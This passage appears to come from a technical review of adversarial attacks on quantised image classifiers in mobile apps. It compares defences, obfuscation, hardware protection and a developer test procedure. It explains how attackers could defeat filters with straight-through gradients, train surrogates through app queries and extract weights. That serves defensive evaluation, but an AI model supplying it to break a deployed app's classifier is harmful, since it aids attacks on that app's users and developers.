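The next table gives the accuracy of the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network under two transferred attacks. To test the training methods, the researchers made the adversarial images against the float version of the defended network. To test the filters, they reused images made against the undefended network.

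| Defence | AutoAttack | Carlini and Wagner, limiting the largest change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 5.6% |
| Defensive distillation | 65.7% | 5.0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 73.2% | 18.0% |
| Feature Squeezing | 70.6% | 71.4% |
| Pixel Defend | 55.2% | 58.6% |

The 73.2% for adversarial training was measured with far smaller perturbations than Li and colleagues' 46.58%, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the AutoAttack images made against the adversarially trained network differed from the originals by an average of only about 0.14 levels per value, whereas Li and colleagues' experiment allowed changes of up to 8 levels.

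Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed budget here, so the length of its perturbation matters more than whether it succeeds. Adversarial training raised the average length from 0.26 to 0.66, or from about 1.2 to 3 levels per value. The defence moved the decision boundary further away, but a person still would not easily notice the perturbation. Defensive distillation left the length at 0.26, so its good result under AutoAttack is probably due to gradient masking. Carlini and Wagner had already broken this defence in 2016. The researchers found Sinkhorn training slightly more robust than PGD training overall.

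None of the training methods adds memory or computing time when the model runs, and this should hold on phones as well as microcontrollers. The accuracy figures may not apply to phones, because the networks tested were much smaller than MobileNetV2.

### Filtering the image and switching precision

Feature Squeezing reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the image before the network receives it. With 5 bits per colour, for instance, the 32 remaining levels are about 8 apart. Pixel values of 100 and 101 both become 99, which removes a perturbation of 1, but a value of 103 becomes 107, so a perturbation of 3 grows to 8.

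This weakness showed in the coffee network. With the filter, the 8-bit version kept only 14.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.2% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 9.5% and 3.3% without it. The researchers suggest that the attacks changed too many pixels for the smoothing to work. That can't be the whole reason, because Carlini and Wagner's attack also changed virtually every pixel value on CIFAR-10, where the filter did well. The coffee perturbations were also larger, at about 1.6 to 1.9 levels per value, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 on CIFAR-10. An attacker might therefore defeat the filter with a slightly larger perturbation budget, without knowing it was there.

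*David and Goliath* did not test an attacker who knew of either filter. The researchers left this test out because filters cause gradient masking, but gradient masking is why the test matters. An attacker who has the app can find the filter in its code and include it in the attack. Smoothing by averaging has an ordinary gradient, and the straight-through estimator can approximate one for the reduction in colour levels, as it does for rounding inside the network. The figures in the table therefore apply only to attackers who ignore the filter.

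Feature Squeezing would need little extra computation on a phone. Among microcontrollers, the researchers recommend it only for those with a signal processor or floating-point unit, and phones have both. A variant meant to detect attacks runs the network twice, with and without the filter, and compares the answers. For MobileNetV2 on a Galaxy S24's graphics processor, that would take about 5.6 milliseconds instead of 2.8.

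Pixel Defend needs much more memory and computation. It uses a generative network to redraw each image to resemble the training data. The version tested has more than two million parameters, too many for a microcontroller with a few megabytes of memory. A phone could store it, but the computation grows with image size, and a 224 by 224 picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 one. Pixel Defend also did worse than Feature Squeezing against most attacks, so there is little reason to prefer it.

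Another defence is to pick a bit width at random for each image, so the attacker doesn't know which version of the network will classify it. Li and colleagues mention a 2021 scheme that does this but don't test it, so their paper offers no evidence that it withstands an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could average the gradients over all the precisions, much as Quantization Aware Attack alternates between two. The defence also needs versions that fail on different images. Switching between float and 8-bit versions would achieve little, because 99% of Yang and colleagues' adversarial images transferred from one to the other. The app would also have to include several versions of the model, or a runtime that can change precision.

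### Encrypting or disguising the model

Zhou and colleagues' attacks succeeded far more often with a rebuilt copy of the target model than with a similar public model. A defence that leaves attackers with only a public model could therefore prevent many successful attacks, even though it doesn't change the classifier itself.

File encryption protects the model only until the app decrypts it in memory. Huang and colleagues note that custom encryption and unusual frameworks can still make the model hard to copy reliably. Apple's encryption for Core ML is stronger, but anyone who controls the phone can still get the model's predictions.

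Obfuscation disguises the model so that a copied file is hard to understand. ModelObfuscator renames the layers, hides their parameters and adds connections and layers that don't affect the result. According to Huang and colleagues, its developers later found that an attacker could defeat it by observing the running app. Their next tool, DynaMO, changes the weights of paired operations so that the correct values emerge only when both run. In tests, it reduced the share of extractable weights from 98.76% to 52.52%.

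False weights alone don't stop an adversarial attack. Suppose two successive layers multiply their input by 0.6 and then by 0.5, and the developer stores 1.2 and 0.25 instead. Both stored weights are wrong, but their product is still 0.3, and so is the gradient. An attacker who copies the complete disguised network can run PGD on it without learning the original weights. The disguise works only if the attacker can't assemble the complete network, which the app itself has to do for every image.

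Another tool, CustomDLCoder, replaces the model file with generated program code for the network. Attackers can then no longer find the network by searching for model files, but decompilers such as *NeuroDeX* already recover networks from other compiled programs.

Developers can also tie a model to its app. MMGuard makes the model useless without a key derived from the app's signature, and it won't run an altered model. This helps against backdoors and stolen models, but not against adversarial images, which work on the genuine model in the genuine app. An attacker can also modify the code that runs the check.

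### Running the model in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of the phone's hardware and software that keeps its memory separate from everything else, including the operating system. If the whole network runs there, an attacker who controls the rest of the phone can't simply copy the decrypted weights. But the protected memory is often small, and the graphics or neural processor is difficult to use from there.

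Many designs therefore protect only part of the network. TSQP is especially relevant to quantised models because it keeps some of the quantisation scales in protected memory and lets the ordinary processor handle the 8-bit operations. A stored weight of 50 represents 0.5 if the scale is 0.01 and 5 if it is 0.1, so the exposed integers alone don't define the network. TensorShield protects the most sensitive weights and runs up to 25 times faster than earlier protected systems.

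An attacker may still be able to recover the weights of a partly protected model. Huang and colleagues describe ArrowMatch, an attack that recovered disguised weights from partly protected language models by comparing them with the weights of public models. Image classifiers in apps are often built from public models too, so a similar comparison might work on them.

In *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025) tested a newer Arm design that removes several of the older limits. It slowed the models, including image classifiers, by at most 22%. The benefit they report is an 8.3% reduction in the success of membership inference, an attack that finds out whether a particular example was in the training data. This result doesn't measure protection against adversarial images.

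| Protection | Reported cost | What the attacker can still use |
|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | About 1% more time, 20% more memory and 3.2 to 59.8 MB of app size | The working network, by observing the app |
| DynaMO | 28.1% more memory | Some of the weights, and the app's answers |
| MMGuard | 449 milliseconds at startup on average | The genuine app, and the code that makes the key |
| TensorShield | 23 to 85 minutes of profiling before release | The unprotected weights, and the app's answers |
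| Arm's newer design | At most 22% more time | The app's answers |

*THEMIS* noted in 2025 that few mobile systems used protected execution and that supporting other companies' models was complicated. Huang and colleagues largely agreed in 2026, because a general solution would have to cover many model formats, operations and delegates.

Even if the model were kept perfectly secret, the attacker would still have a working classifier, because the app has to label pictures on the attacker's phone, where no server can limit the number of queries. *Breaking TinyML* needed 50,000 predictions to train an effective surrogate. At 2.8 milliseconds each, that many predictions would take less than two and a half minutes, or under three with a 22% slowdown. Showing only the label, without the scores, would hinder some attacks, but not the Boundary attack. Of these protections, Huang and colleagues' overview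 lists only software obfuscation as mitigating adversarial attacks. It lists protected hardware only as a way to prevent theft of the model.

### A test for the model that ships

Zhou and colleagues advise developers to test their phone models with white-box attacks. The developer should rebuild the exact model file in the app, rather than the float original, as a network that supports gradients. This copy should include any filter the app applies and the integer rounding, with a straight-through estimator for the rounding's gradients. Before attacking the copy, the developer should check that it gives unaltered images the same labels as the phone does.

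The test images should be ones that every target phone and processor labels correctly. PGD then attacks the copy from several random starts, with budgets of, say, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixel levels. An extra run at 128 levels checks that the attack works. That budget can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If the network still seems accurate, the attack has failed, perhaps because of masked gradients.

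The developer next saves the images in the format the app receives, such as PNG or JPEG, and opens them with the app's code for decoding, cropping and resizing. Each target phone classifies them on its main processor and on each delegate the app may use. The developer must check a log to confirm which processor ran the model, and must put unaltered images through the same steps for comparison. An app that uses the camera also needs a test with photographs of printed or on-screen images.

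Comparing the success rates at each stage shows where an attack weakens. Suppose that, of 1,000 images, 880 fool the copy before saving, 850 after saving and 840 on the phone's CPU. Saving then lowers the success rate by 3 percentage points, and moving to the phone lowers it by one more. If only 600 succeed on the graphics processor, the developer shouldn't call that processor more robust unless an attack on a copy that imitates its arithmetic does no better. The developer also has to repeat the test after changing the converter, the sample images used for quantisation or the delegate.
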